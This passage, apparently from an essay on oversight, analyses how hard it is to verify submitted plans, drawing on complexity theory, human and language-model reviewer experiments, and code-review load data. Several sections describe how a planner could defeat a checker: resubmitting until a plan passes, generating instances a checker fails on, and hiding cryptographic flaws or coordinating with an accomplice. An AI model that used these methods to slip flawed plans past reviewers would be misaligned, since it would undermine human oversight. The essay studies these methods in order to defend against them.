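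The theorem therefore covers a tolerance of one in a billion only if m is at most 29, since 2^-30 is less than one in a billion. A policy with 29 input bits has about 537 million inputs, and the reviewer can try them all. For 60 input bits, the theorem applies only to tolerances below about one in a billion billion. So as systems get more complex, a fixed tolerance falls further outside the range the theorem covers, which is the opposite of what Yao concludes. At any fixed tolerance, the cases the theorem covers have fewer inputs than the number of runs sampling would need.

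Deciding whether an error rate is above or below exactly one in a billion is still hard for large m, for the same reason the PP-complete threshold problem is hard. But a reviewer can leave a gap, for example by aiming to accept policies with error rates below half the limit and reject those with rates above the full limit. About 35 billion random runs can tell these two groups apart with roughly 95% confidence either way, whatever the value of m.

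Yao also claims that a policy can hide unsafe behaviour behind a cryptographic function, so that a verifier would need exponential effort to detect it. In the construction, the policy is unsafe whenever the first bit of a pseudorandom function's output is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it with probability about one in a thousand. A policy could use a much rarer trigger, but if inputs arrive at random, a trigger rare enough to be missed by billions of tests is too rare to matter at a tolerance of one in a billion.

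Other parts of the paper are more convincing. Yao points out that learning about a one-in-a-million disaster from experience takes millions of independent samples. This agrees with the 3/N rule, and real-world samples of disasters are much harder to get than simulated ones. The paper also proves that for any fixed set of tests, some policy passes all of them and fails on another input, which is a good reason to draw the test cases at random after the planner has submitted its plan.

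### What the numbers take for granted

All of these confidence levels account only for random sampling error. They assume that the reviewer samples from the right distribution, and small errors in it can matter a lot for rare failures. In the example with six broken parts, the rate of one in a trillion depends on the parts breaking independently. If a power surge destroys all six once in ten thousand attempts, the true failure rate is a hundred million times higher, and more runs from the distribution that assumes independence won't reveal it.

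The simulator also has to be faithful. If it leaves out that a valve sticks in cold weather, three billion runs without a failure can't rule out a failure in cold weather. A reviewer who thinks there is a 1% chance of such an omission can't be more than about 99% sure of the result, however many runs there are.

Hoeffding's bound also assumes that the plan doesn't depend on the sample. If a planner tests a million candidates on the same 38,000 runs and submits the best, some of that plan's high score may be luck. To guarantee a margin of 0.01 for all million candidates at once, the sample has to grow to about 107,000 runs. Testing the submitted plan on fresh runs avoids the need for a larger sample, but repeated submissions bring the problem back. A plan that fails once in a million runs passes a test of 3 million runs about 5% of the time, so a planner that submits 14 such plans has a better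 than even chance of getting one through.

Finally, an average over initial states can hide a condition under which the plan always fails. Suppose a plan fails only when forty switches are set in one particular combination, and the reviewer treats all combinations as equally likely. A million runs will almost certainly miss the failure. If that combination is the factory setting, the plan will fail the first time anyone uses it on new equipment.

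## Does computational hardness predict how hard review is for people?

In many organisations, a person reviews the plan by reading it, without an automated checker. Complexity classes describe how work grows as inputs get longer without limit, but a person has a fixed number of hours and can keep only a few things in mind at once. A plan can be too much for a person to review even if the work of checking grows slowly with its length, or it can be so small that the growth rate doesn't matter.

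A program can check a 10,000-step plan with no uncertainty by running one quick simulation. A person who needs a minute for each step would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks, and would probably make a mistake. If they misread one step in a thousand, their chance of reading all 10,000 correctly is about 0.005%.

Checking plans like this is coNP-complete in general, but a ten-step plan with six unknown facts has at most 64 initial states and 640 steps to simulate. At a minute a step, the same person would finish in under 11 hours, which is a day or two of work, compared with a month for the check from the easy class.

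In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) proves that deciding whether a set of rules with ambiguous terms has a consistent reading is NP-complete. Young concludes that an AI system that answers such questions about as fast as people expect cannot be checking completely. That may be right for hundreds of interdependent terms, but it is wrong for the paper's own example, which has only three terms with two meanings each. These give eight possible readings, and anyone can confirm with a pencil in a few minutes that the constraints leave five of them.

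### Experiments with hard problems

Psychologists have tested whether people find the same problems hard as computers do. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stayed under a limit, a task that is NP-hard in general. They had two attempts of up to four minutes at each problem and earned more the closer they came to the best possible value.

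Participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts. They submitted 14 different sets on average, and a random search of that length would have found the best one about 10% of the time. Their success rate ranged from 2.7% on the hardest problem to 74.4% on the easiest, although all eight problems came from the same complexity class and were of similar size.

Part of the variation came from how well a simple rule worked on each problem. The rule is to keep adding the item with the most value per unit of weight. Suppose the weight limit is 10, item A weighs 6 and is worth 9, and items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The rule picks A first, and then nothing else fits. But if you put B in first and then follow the rule, you get B and C, worth 14. Sahni-k is the number of items you have to choose by trial before the rule finds the best set, which is 1 here. Murawski and Bossaerts found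 that success fell as Sahni-k rose and as the number of items rose. *Not so smart?*, an experiment on stimulant drugs, found the same pattern with Sahni-k between 0 and 4, and its participants solved 50.3% of the problems.

People came much closer to the best value than these success rates suggest, reaching 97.4% of it on average. This is unsurprising in theory, since fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the best value for knapsack problems. But the participants who found the best set didn't seem to realise it, and most of them kept searching long after they had stopped improving. Recognising the best set means knowing that no better one exists, and nobody knows a short proof of that for every knapsack problem. Similarly, a reviewer who has looked for a counterexample to a plan and found none still can't be sure that none exists.

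*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) tested people on yes-or-no questions, which are closer to what a reviewer decides than Murawski and Bossaerts' task of finding the best answer. One group of 24 people judged whether formulas with three literals per clause were satisfiable. Another group of 23 judged whether a route no longer than a given length could connect 20 cities, a version of the travelling-salesman problem. The researchers compared the results with those of their 2021 experiment, in which people judged whether a knapsack could reach a target value.

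Like the random formulas described earlier, random problems of the other two kinds tend to be hardest for computers near a threshold, where about half have the answer yes. People also did worse there:

| Task | Size | Time limit | Average accuracy | Odds of a right answer near the threshold, compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 s | 83% | about 1/4 |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 s | 85% | about 1/8 |
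| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 110 s | 87% | about 1/5 |

These effects are large. A person who was right 95% of the time away from the threshold would be right about 83% of the time near it on knapsacks, 80% on formulas and 70% on routes. Guessing would give 50%. People did worse near the threshold even though they spent about 16 seconds longer on formulas and 5 seconds longer on routes.

Franco and colleagues then tested whether an instance's distance from the borderline predicted accuracy. A knapsack question is close to the borderline if it asks for a value of 100 and the best possible is 101, and far from it if the best possible is 150. This distance explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling-salesman instances and 47% between knapsack instances, but only 17% between formulas. So the computational hardness of an instance does predict how hard it is for people. The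 complexity class could not have predicted any of these differences, because all three problems are NP-complete and all the instances within each task were the same size.

Distance from the borderline is the better measure, but a reviewer can't easily use it, because computing it means solving the instance or a harder version of it. Position relative to the threshold is easy to compute, but it describes only the average of many random instances, and real plans are not random.

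The formulas were also tiny, with only five variables. That gives 32 possible assignments, so a person with paper and enough time could try them all. The researchers limited each trial to 20 clicks to discourage trial and error. Under these conditions, people took a minute on average and were wrong 13% of the time on problems that a computer solves instantly.

These experiments measured solving, but the satisfiability task resembles review because, as shown earlier, checking a conformant plan can be turned into a satisfiability question in which a satisfying assignment is a counterexample. When a satisfying assignment existed, participants' odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high as when none existed, and they spent about 35 seconds less on the formula. Each additional satisfying assignment nearly doubled the odds of a right answer. If people review plans in the same way,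 they are most likely to approve a bad plan when it fails from only one or two initial states. That is a guess from one task, since the travelling-salesman and knapsack tasks showed no clear effect of this kind. Reviewers with a world model and a whole day might also do much better than these students, who had 110 seconds.

### How many things interact

If complexity classes are a poor guide to what people can do, complexity theory may still offer a better one. Cognitive scientists have long argued about how complexity theory applies to people, because many theories of the mind imply that people routinely solve NP-hard problems. The tractable cognition thesis holds that a theory of the mind is believable only if a brain with limited resources could do the computation it describes. Many researchers took this to mean that the computation must run in polynomial time.

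Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that this requirement is too strict. A problem can be NP-hard in general and still be easy on every input people meet, if some feature of those inputs stays small. She proposed requiring fixed-parameter tractability instead, which allows the running time to grow explosively with that feature, k, but only polynomially with the input's length, n. The running time is at most f(k) × n^c, where f can be any function and c is a constant.

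Brute-force plan checking fits this form if k is the number of unknown facts. A person checking a 20-step plan has to trace 160 steps with three unknown facts and 20,480 with ten. If the facts fall into separate groups, as they did for the sixty pumps without a latch, k is only the size of the largest group.

A 2005 study by Graeme Halford and colleagues provides some evidence on how large k can be before people can no longer follow a problem. The researchers asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on the others, so the variables can't be considered one at a time. Accuracy and speed fell sharply between three interacting variables and four, and with five, people did no better than chance. Reviewing a plan is a different task, and a reviewer can work through cases one by one on paper, but the result suggests that people can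 grasp a plan as a whole only if very few of its unknown facts interact. To judge whether a person can follow a plan, it therefore makes sense to look first at how many unknown facts interact at any point, and then at how long the plan is.

Van Rooij proposed a limit on theories of the mind, not a way to estimate working hours. Like the classes it replaces, her proposal does not restrict the constants. The 10,000-step plan has no unknown facts, so it passes the test easily, but reviewing it still takes four weeks.

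### Language models as reviewers

An organisation that can't spare four weeks might ask a language model to read the plan. Results are already good on plans with no uncertainty. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge whether plans from the PlanBench benchmark were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time. It approved few bad plans but rejected about a third of the good ones. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, was right 99.59% of the time.

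Ramani and colleagues also had the language models translate each plan into a formal description, which a separate program checked. GPT-5 did worse this way. About 7% of its translations gave no usable verdict, and it was right on 95.89% of the rest. Some translations passed the check without matching what the original plan meant. The researchers still favour formal checking because it gives guarantees, but the guarantees apply to the translation, so the reviewer also has to trust that the translation matches the plan.

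PlanBench is now an easy test. Its plans for stacking blocks need at most 16 steps, and according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash can produce correct plans for about 97% of a selection of PlanBench tasks without extra tools. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes small language models trained to judge plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. They stayed accurate on some domains but became less accurate on one version of a domain called Colors. Simulating any of these plans takes linear time, so the complexity class can't predict this difference either.

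For plans with unknown facts, the closest evidence comes from satisfiability problems. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested language models on random formulas with 75 variables. A SAT solver worked hardest near the threshold where such formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, but the effort that the language models reported did not peak there. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula, so they were nearly always right well below the threshold and nearly always wrong well above it. A reviewer could not have used a high score well below the threshold as evidence that a model could solve the formulas.

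To guard against lucky guessing, the researchers paired each unsatisfiable formula with a nearly identical satisfiable one and counted a pair only if the language model got both right. Random guessing would get a quarter of pairs right. GPT-5 got 79% right when the formulas had 25 variables and 35% when they had 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit.

Language models can fail even on problems in an easy class. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used formulas with at most two literals per clause, whose satisfiability can be tested quickly. They phrased the clauses as everyday statements, such as who is on the blue team. On one family of unsatisfiable formulas, accuracy fell as the number of clauses grew from 5 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.7% to 40.0%, Alibaba's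 Qwen3-Next-80B from 100% to 76.7%, and a smaller model from Microsoft's Phi family from 83.3% to zero.

Language models tended to claim an assignment that didn't exist, whereas people in Franco and colleagues' task tended to miss one that did. In a plan check, the models' error means reporting a counterexample to a good plan, which a reviewer can easily catch by asking for the initial state and checking it. A verdict of "no counterexample" is harder to check because it doesn't come with a state to test.

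The satisfiability figures are also going out of date. GPT-5 was among the newest language models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and later ones are much stronger at related tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested language models without tools on 360 new planning problems that had no unknown facts. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

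That study tested planning, but it also shows how much reviewers will have to read. Many of the plans ran to hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. At a minute a step, a person would need about 29 hours to review that plan, and longer if it were harder to follow than one a colleague would write. The researchers checked the plans with VAL, a standard plan validation program, rather than by hand.

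They could do so because each problem came with a formal world model. A reviewer who has a formal model should use a validator or a SAT solver, and a language model that can run programs could call either itself. Relying on a language model's own reading makes most sense when nobody has written down the world model, but those plans also make it hardest to measure how often the language model is right.

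### When there are too many plans

How hard review is also depends on how many plans arrive. This is easiest to see at software companies, where AI has sharply increased the number of changes developers submit. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double merged pull requests per engineer using AI. Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled. Because the company had also grown, total pull requests had increased 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had increased only 1.5-fold. The load per reviewer had therefore doubled, and the typical pull request had grown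 from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without writing anything. It looks as if each person had a roughly fixed capacity for careful review, and the rest of the growth went to silent approvals and AI reviewers.

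This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and He and colleagues regard it as an unusually favourable setting. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds that reviewers of public code from 224 organisations wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, whether or not AI had helped to write the code. Pull requests written with AI were also less likely to get any human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it.

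Neither study shows whether reviewers caught fewer mistakes. He and colleagues measured how many pull requests got a review, how many comments people wrote and how long approval took. Their closest measure of quality was how often developers later undid a change, which stayed flat or fell slightly. That could mean that the code was good, that the AI reviewers caught the mistakes, or that the mistakes had not been found yet. The researchers say that the measure misses defects and incidents.

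Experiments on visual search suggest that reviewers may also miss more problems when problems are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, although each image was no harder to search. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect mostly disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, so some misses were probably slips of the hand. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on plan after plan could make the same slips.

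Airports deal with this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage and recording how many the screeners notice. An organisation could test its plan reviewers the same way, by mixing in plans that have a known counterexample and counting how many the reviewers reject. This would measure how often reviewers catch faults, which the pull-request studies could not do, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

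## Can a planner find plans that a given checker cannot handle?

Checkers have performed well on plans and formulas that nobody picked to make a particular checker fail. But a planner might be able to study its checker or test many plans on it, which would make good average performance much less reassuring. Sorting is a small example of this problem that programmers understand completely.

### An opponent that watches a sorting program

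Quicksort, a sorting method, picks one item as the pivot and compares the others with it. It then splits the list into smaller and larger items and sorts each part the same way. If the pivots land near the middle, the parts shrink fast. With random pivots, 4,096 items take about 57,000 comparisons on average. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each round removes only one item, and the total is 4,095 + 4,094 + … + 1, or about 8.4 million.

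Programmers choose pivots carefully to avoid this. But McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, described one opponent that defeats almost any version. The standard quicksort in the C programming language never looks at the data. It calls a comparison function, which the user supplies, to find out which of two items is larger. McIlroy wrote a comparison function that invents the data while the sort is running:

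- At the start, no item has a value.
- When the sort compares two items without values, the function gives one of them the lowest unused number and reports the other as larger.
- When only one of the two items has a value, the function reports the other as larger.
- The function guesses which item is the pivot and gives it a value as early as possible.

The pivot gets its value by the second comparison between items without values, so almost everything else ends up above it. When the sort finishes, the function has a complete list of values that fits all its answers. A test program in the OpenBSD operating system, OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, lists how many comparisons several methods make against this opponent on 4,096 items:

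| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Heapsort | 48,233 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |

Random pivots don't help here because the opponent sees each random choice before it answers. They would help if the opponent had to submit the whole list before any pivots were chosen, since a list that is bad for one set of random choices is almost certainly fine for another. The same reasoning supports the earlier advice to draw test cases only after the planner has submitted its plan.

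Introsort starts as quicksort but avoids its worst case by switching to a method with a guaranteed speed, such as heapsort, if the splitting goes on too long. A plan checker has no such fallback, because no known method for checking plans is fast on every input.

### Using a checker against itself

If no fast method solves satisfiability, every fast method that attempts it fails on some inputs that another program can find. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved this in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case …*, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a program with access to random numbers can decide in polynomial time, with at most one chance in three of a wrong answer on any input. Most theorists accept the assumption, for much the same reasons they believe P and NP differ.

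Under this assumption, every polynomial-time SAT algorithm has a polynomial-time sampler, a program that generates formulas on which the algorithm often errs. The same holds for plan checkers, because the formula-carrying construction described earlier turns formulas into plans.

The proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm S that either finds a satisfying assignment or gives up. S never reports an assignment that doesn't work, so its only error is to give up on a satisfiable formula. The sampler works like this:

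1. Choose a length n and consider the statement "S gives up on some satisfiable formula of length n".
2. This statement has a short certificate, namely such a formula together with a satisfying assignment. Anyone can verify it by testing the assignment and running S once. The statement therefore belongs to NP, and a standard translation turns it into a formula F that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true.
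3. Run S on F.
4. If S gives up on F, output F.
5. If S finds a satisfying assignment for F, that assignment spells out a formula on which S gives up. Output that formula.

If the statement is true, the output is a satisfiable formula on which S fails, whatever the result of step 3. If P and NP differ, the statement is true for infinitely many lengths, because otherwise S would solve SAT on all but finitely many formulas.

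An algorithm that only answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" can be wrong in both directions. Gutfreund and colleagues use its answers to search for a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time. Suppose it answers "satisfiable" for the formula (a or b) and (not-a or c). Setting a to true leaves the formula c, and setting a to false leaves the formula b. If the algorithm answers "unsatisfiable" for both, its answers are inconsistent, because any assignment that satisfies the original formula must also satisfy one of the two smaller ones. In this example the last two answers are wrong. In a large formula, the sampler can't determine which of the three answers is wrong, so it outputs one of the three formulas at random.

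That uncertainty limits the error rate the theorem can guarantee. Gutfreund and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many lengths, a deterministic algorithm errs on at least one in six of the sampler's formulas and a randomised one on at least 3%. They did not try to optimise the 3% figure. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, raised it to just under one third, using samplers whose formulas can vary in length.

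Vereshchagin's improvement comes from how the sampler chooses among the three formulas. The sampler runs the algorithm many times on each one. If the algorithm gives its more common answer less than two thirds of the time on some formula, the sampler outputs that formula, because the algorithm will be wrong on it about a third of the time or more, whichever answer is correct. Otherwise, the sampler picks one of the three at random, with probabilities set so that the overall error rate is the same whichever of the algorithm's usual answers is wrong. If the algorithm is 90% consistent on all three, the probabilities are equal. It then errs 90% of the time on the formula where its usual answer is wrong and 10% of the time on each of the others, about 37% overall. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, and Vereshchagin leaves open whether a sampler can force an error rate that high.

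Samplers do much better against an algorithm that searches for satisfying assignments. Vereshchagin reports a proof that, for infinitely many lengths, such an algorithm can fail on nearly all of a sampler's formulas, even though all of them are satisfiable.

A satisfiable formula corresponds to a plan with a counterexample, so this second kind of sampler produces only bad plans. A reviewer who rejects every plan on which the checker gives up therefore rejects no good plans from this sampler. A reviewer who approves those plans would approve a bad plan almost every time.

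### How much the theorem gives a planner

The sampler runs the checker as one of its steps, so it needs more time than the checker. Gutfreund and colleagues consider this the basic difference from cryptography, where a code has to withstand attackers who can use more computing time than its users. The theorem therefore does not cover a reviewer who uses much more computing time than the planner.

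The construction is also far too large to use against a real solver. Formula F has to describe a complete run of the checker. A solver that runs for 5,000 seconds at a billion steps a second before giving up takes 5 trillion steps. With even one variable for each step, F would be about a million times larger than the biggest formulas that solvers handle. A planner trying to exhaust a current solver would do better with the small random formulas and pigeonhole formulas described earlier, but specialists already know about those weak points. The theorem implies that, if NP is not contained in BPP, other weak points will always remain after the known ones are fixed.

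Keeping the checker secret may not be enough protection either. The sampler of Gutfreund and colleagues needs the checker's code, but they describe a 2006 method by Albert Atserias that does not. Given any small logic circuit, his method finds formulas that are hard for it by submitting formulas and looking at the answers.

Each sampler is built for one checker, and the theorem doesn't provide a single polynomial-time sampler that defeats every checker. One sampler is enough if it can run for slightly more than polynomial time. It picks a program at random from the start of a list of all possible programs, runs it for, say, n^(log n) steps, and outputs the formula the program produces. As n grows, it draws from a longer part of the list, which eventually includes the sampler built for any given checker. Every checker therefore errs at some rate on this one sampler's formulas. The rate falls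 towards zero as n grows, but Gutfreund and colleagues can make it fall as slowly as they like.

Gutfreund and colleagues prove that if SAT is hard in the worst case, no single fast algorithm does well on every source of formulas that a fast program could generate. They call the world this rules out Super-Heuristica. A fast checker's good results therefore always depend on where the plans came from. A reviewer who tested a checker on last year's plans has evidence about plans from the same source, and a new planner may be a different source.

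### Five possible worlds

A reviewer could respond to a new planner by designing a new checker for its plans. Whether that works depends on whether there are sources of problems that are hard for every fast method.

Average-case complexity, which Leonid Levin founded in the 1980s, studies such questions. Researchers in the field study whether some fast method succeeds on nearly all the instances of a problem that come from a given source. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) sorts the possible answers into five possible worlds, and nobody has proved which one is ours.

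He illustrated them with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. The young Gauss has embarrassed his teacher, Professor Grouse, by solving a tedious sum at once, and Grouse wants revenge. He needs a problem that Gauss can't solve, but he also has to present the answer to the class afterwards. Grouse's position resembles a planner's, and Gauss's resembles a checker's:

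| World | What is true there | What a planner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something nearly as good | Nothing, because a fast checker handles every plan |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Find a plan that defeats the checker, at about the cost of checking it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Quickly produce plans that nobody can check, without knowing whether they work |
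| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Quickly produce a plan with a flaw that it knows and no fast checker can find |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Also agree on such a flaw with an accomplice, in messages that the reviewer can read |

In Heuristica, Impagliazzo's hypothetical world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, hard instances exist but are hard to find. In his example, the teacher Grouse spends a week looking for a problem that will occupy his student Gauss for more than a day, and a year looking for one that will occupy him for more than a month. A reviewer with about as much computing power as the planner would therefore be fairly safe, but one with a hundredth of it would not.

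In Heuristica, the time needed to check a plan also depends on all the work that led to it, including earlier plans and checks. Suppose checking a plan always takes twice as long as that work, and the planner uses the result of each check to produce its next plan. If the first plan takes a day to produce, checking it takes two. The second plan then follows three days of work and takes six days to check, and the third follows nine days of work and takes 18. The checking time triples each round, even if the plans are all the same length.

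Impagliazzo also worries about optimised designs in Heuristica. A fast program might correctly judge nearly all circuits but fail on the smallest circuit for a given task, which is the one an engineer wants. Finding that circuit seems to take exponential time, so Heuristica does not guarantee that it is easy to check. For the same reason, the best-scoring plan out of an enormous number of candidates could be hard to check, even if the planner was only trying to get a good score.

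In Pessiland, Grouse can easily pose problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Pessiland has no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly all inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,051, and for numbers with hundreds of digits nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. With a one-way function, Grouse could choose the answer first and derive the problem from it. In Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024), Impagliazzo distinguishes a problem, whose answer the person posing it might not know, from a puzzle, which somebody designed with an answer in mind, and in these terms Pessiland has no hard puzzles.

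The cryptographer Yuval Ishai said in Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) that most of his colleagues think we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, though he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania closest to the real world because nobody had broken the main public-key systems, but he also called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". The planner needs only one-way functions to hide a flaw, so it could still do so without public-key cryptography.

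Theorists have not ruled out any of the worlds. According to *Average-Case Hardness of NP and PH from Worst-Case Fine-Grained Assumptions* (Chen, Hirahara and Vafa, 2022), several standard proof techniques provably cannot exclude Heuristica. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still lists such barriers. So the theorems about plan checking, which concern the worst case, don't imply that a planner can easily find hard plans for every checker. People believe it can on the same evidence that they believe modern encryption is secure, mainly that many capable people have tried to break encryption and failed.

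The theory also gives little information about particular kinds of plans. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that nobody has yet found the right techniques for applying it to natural problems and natural sources of instances. Even if we live in Cryptomania, a reviewer can't infer from that whether the maintenance plans for one power station are hard to check.

### Does the planner have to know whether its plan works?

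One objection is that a planner could not exploit uncheckable plans. If no fast program can tell whether a plan works, the planner can't tell either, so it can't deliberately choose a bad one.

This is right about Pessiland, at least if choosing a bad plan means knowing where the flaw is. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania it is wrong, because the planner doesn't have to check anything. It can choose the counterexample first and build the plan around it, as Grouse does with his answer. "Knowing" a flaw here only means having the counterexample, which doesn't require intention or understanding.

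A planner may not even need one-way functions to defeat one particular checker. Gutfreund and colleagues discuss a "dream-breaker", a procedure that outputs a formula on which a given algorithm fails, together with a satisfying assignment. Their own sampler doesn't always provide the assignment, because when the algorithm gives up on a formula, the sampler outputs that formula without a solution. Vereshchagin reports a later result that fills this gap. If NP is not contained in BPP, then for any fast randomised algorithm that searches for satisfying assignments, there is a sampler that, for infinitely many lengths, produces formulas with solutions when the algorithm usually fails to find any. A planner using this sampler would have a counterexample that this checker would usually miss, though a different checker might find it.

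A planner could also know that its plan is flawed without knowing where. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) proved in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* that if some NP problem is hard on average at all sufficiently large sizes, then a fast program can generate instances that always have a solution, although no fast program can reliably find one. In this sense, Grouse's task is no harder if every problem he poses must have a solution. In Pessiland, these instances come from problems in which every instance has a solution.

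A counting argument can prove that a solution exists without finding one. Suppose a function turns every string of 60 bits into a string of 59 bits. There are twice as many inputs as outputs, so at least two inputs must give the same output. A plan that failed exactly when the unknown facts encoded two such inputs would certainly have a counterexample, but finding one might be very hard for both the checker and the planner. With 60 bits, a computer could find such a pair by trying about a billion inputs and comparing their outputs, so a hard example would need longer strings and a suitable function.

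The planner may also not know whether its plan works. It could choose a plan that scores well on something else, such as cost or speed, and that plan could happen to be one that nobody can check. In that case, the objection shows only that the planner did not pick a bad plan on purpose, and the reviewer still doesn't know how good the plan is. The next section considers whether a planner's search would tend to find such plans.

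The objection is most useful when the planner knows that its plan works. This knowledge usually comes from how it built the plan, so the reviewer can ask for the reasoning in a form that a program can check. One example is the record of which step belongs to which task, mentioned earlier for plans that have to follow a procedure. If the planner can't supply such an argument, its claim that the plan works is no stronger than the reviewer's own tests.

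Whatever cryptography the planner uses, enough runs from random initial states will reveal any flaw that isn't very rare among the states the reviewer samples from. A rarer flaw is most dangerous if someone can bring about the initial state that makes the plan fail, so a reviewer worried about planted flaws should ask who or what controls the initial state.

### Noise that the planner does not control

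Hard instances are often fragile, which is another reason for reviewers to be optimistic. If small random disturbances usually make a hard instance easy, a planner can't use it, because real conditions won't stay exactly as the planner needs them.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed this idea in 2001 to explain a puzzle about the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best solution under linear constraints. It was fast in practice, but researchers had constructed instances on which it took exponential time. Spielman and Teng proposed a measure between the worst case and the average case, called smoothed complexity. If T(x) is the running time on input x, r is random noise and σ sets its size, the three measures are:

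- Worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x of a given size
- Average case: the average of T(x) over random inputs x
- Smoothed: the maximum, over all inputs x of a given size, of the average of T(x + σr) over the noise r

In the smoothed measure, an opponent chooses the input and noise then changes it slightly. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Some inputs still make the method slow, but they are so isolated that a little noise almost always moves an input away from them.

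Some of the difficulty in plans depends on exact numbers. Suppose a plan has to choose jobs that fill exactly 1,000 hours of machine time. Whether some set of jobs adds up to exactly 1,000 can be a hard question, but the answer matters little if each job's real duration varies by a few minutes. In 2004, René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that, for a broad class of problems about choosing the best set of items, noise on the numbers makes the problem easy if and only if a fast randomised method exists for instances whose numbers are all small. Such a method exists for knapsack problems but, under the usual assumptions, not for the travelling-salesman problem, which stays hard even when every distance is 1 or 2.

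Logical constraints contain no numbers that noise could change slightly. A fact is true or false, and a clause either contains a literal or doesn't, so even the smallest change is large. We can still define noise for them, for example by negating each literal with a small probability. But this makes the formula more like a random formula, and random formulas near the satisfiability threshold are among the hardest for solvers. Uriel Feige showed in 2007 that a program can quickly prove most noisy three-literal formulas unsatisfiable if they have somewhat more than n^1.5 clauses, where n is the number of variables. With 600 variables, that is about 15,000 clauses, whereas formulas near the threshold have about 2,560. Nobody knows a fast method that works for those in general.

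Noise in carrying out the plan can help the reviewer more. Suppose each note step in the formula-carrying plan for a random formula with 600 variables and 2,560 clauses has a one in ten chance of doing nothing. In a typical run, about 620 clauses lose one literal, about 70 lose two, and two or three lose all of them. The shortened clauses force so many values that a solver would almost always find a contradiction immediately. For nearly any random pattern of failures, the reviewer could therefore confirm in a fraction of a second that the plan works from every initial state.

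But this depends on a high failure rate. If a step fails one time in a thousand, only about eight of the 7,680 literals disappear, and the formula stays about as hard as before. A planner could get the rate that low by repeating each note three times, which it might do just to make the plan more reliable. With enough repetition, logical steps can tolerate noise that would make an exact sum of durations wrong.

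Noise in the initial state makes planted flaws less likely to cause a failure. Suppose a plan fails only if 40 facts have particular values, and someone sets them to those values. If each fact then changes independently with probability 10%, all 40 keep those values only about 1.5% of the time. If the probability is 1%, they all keep them about 67% of the time.

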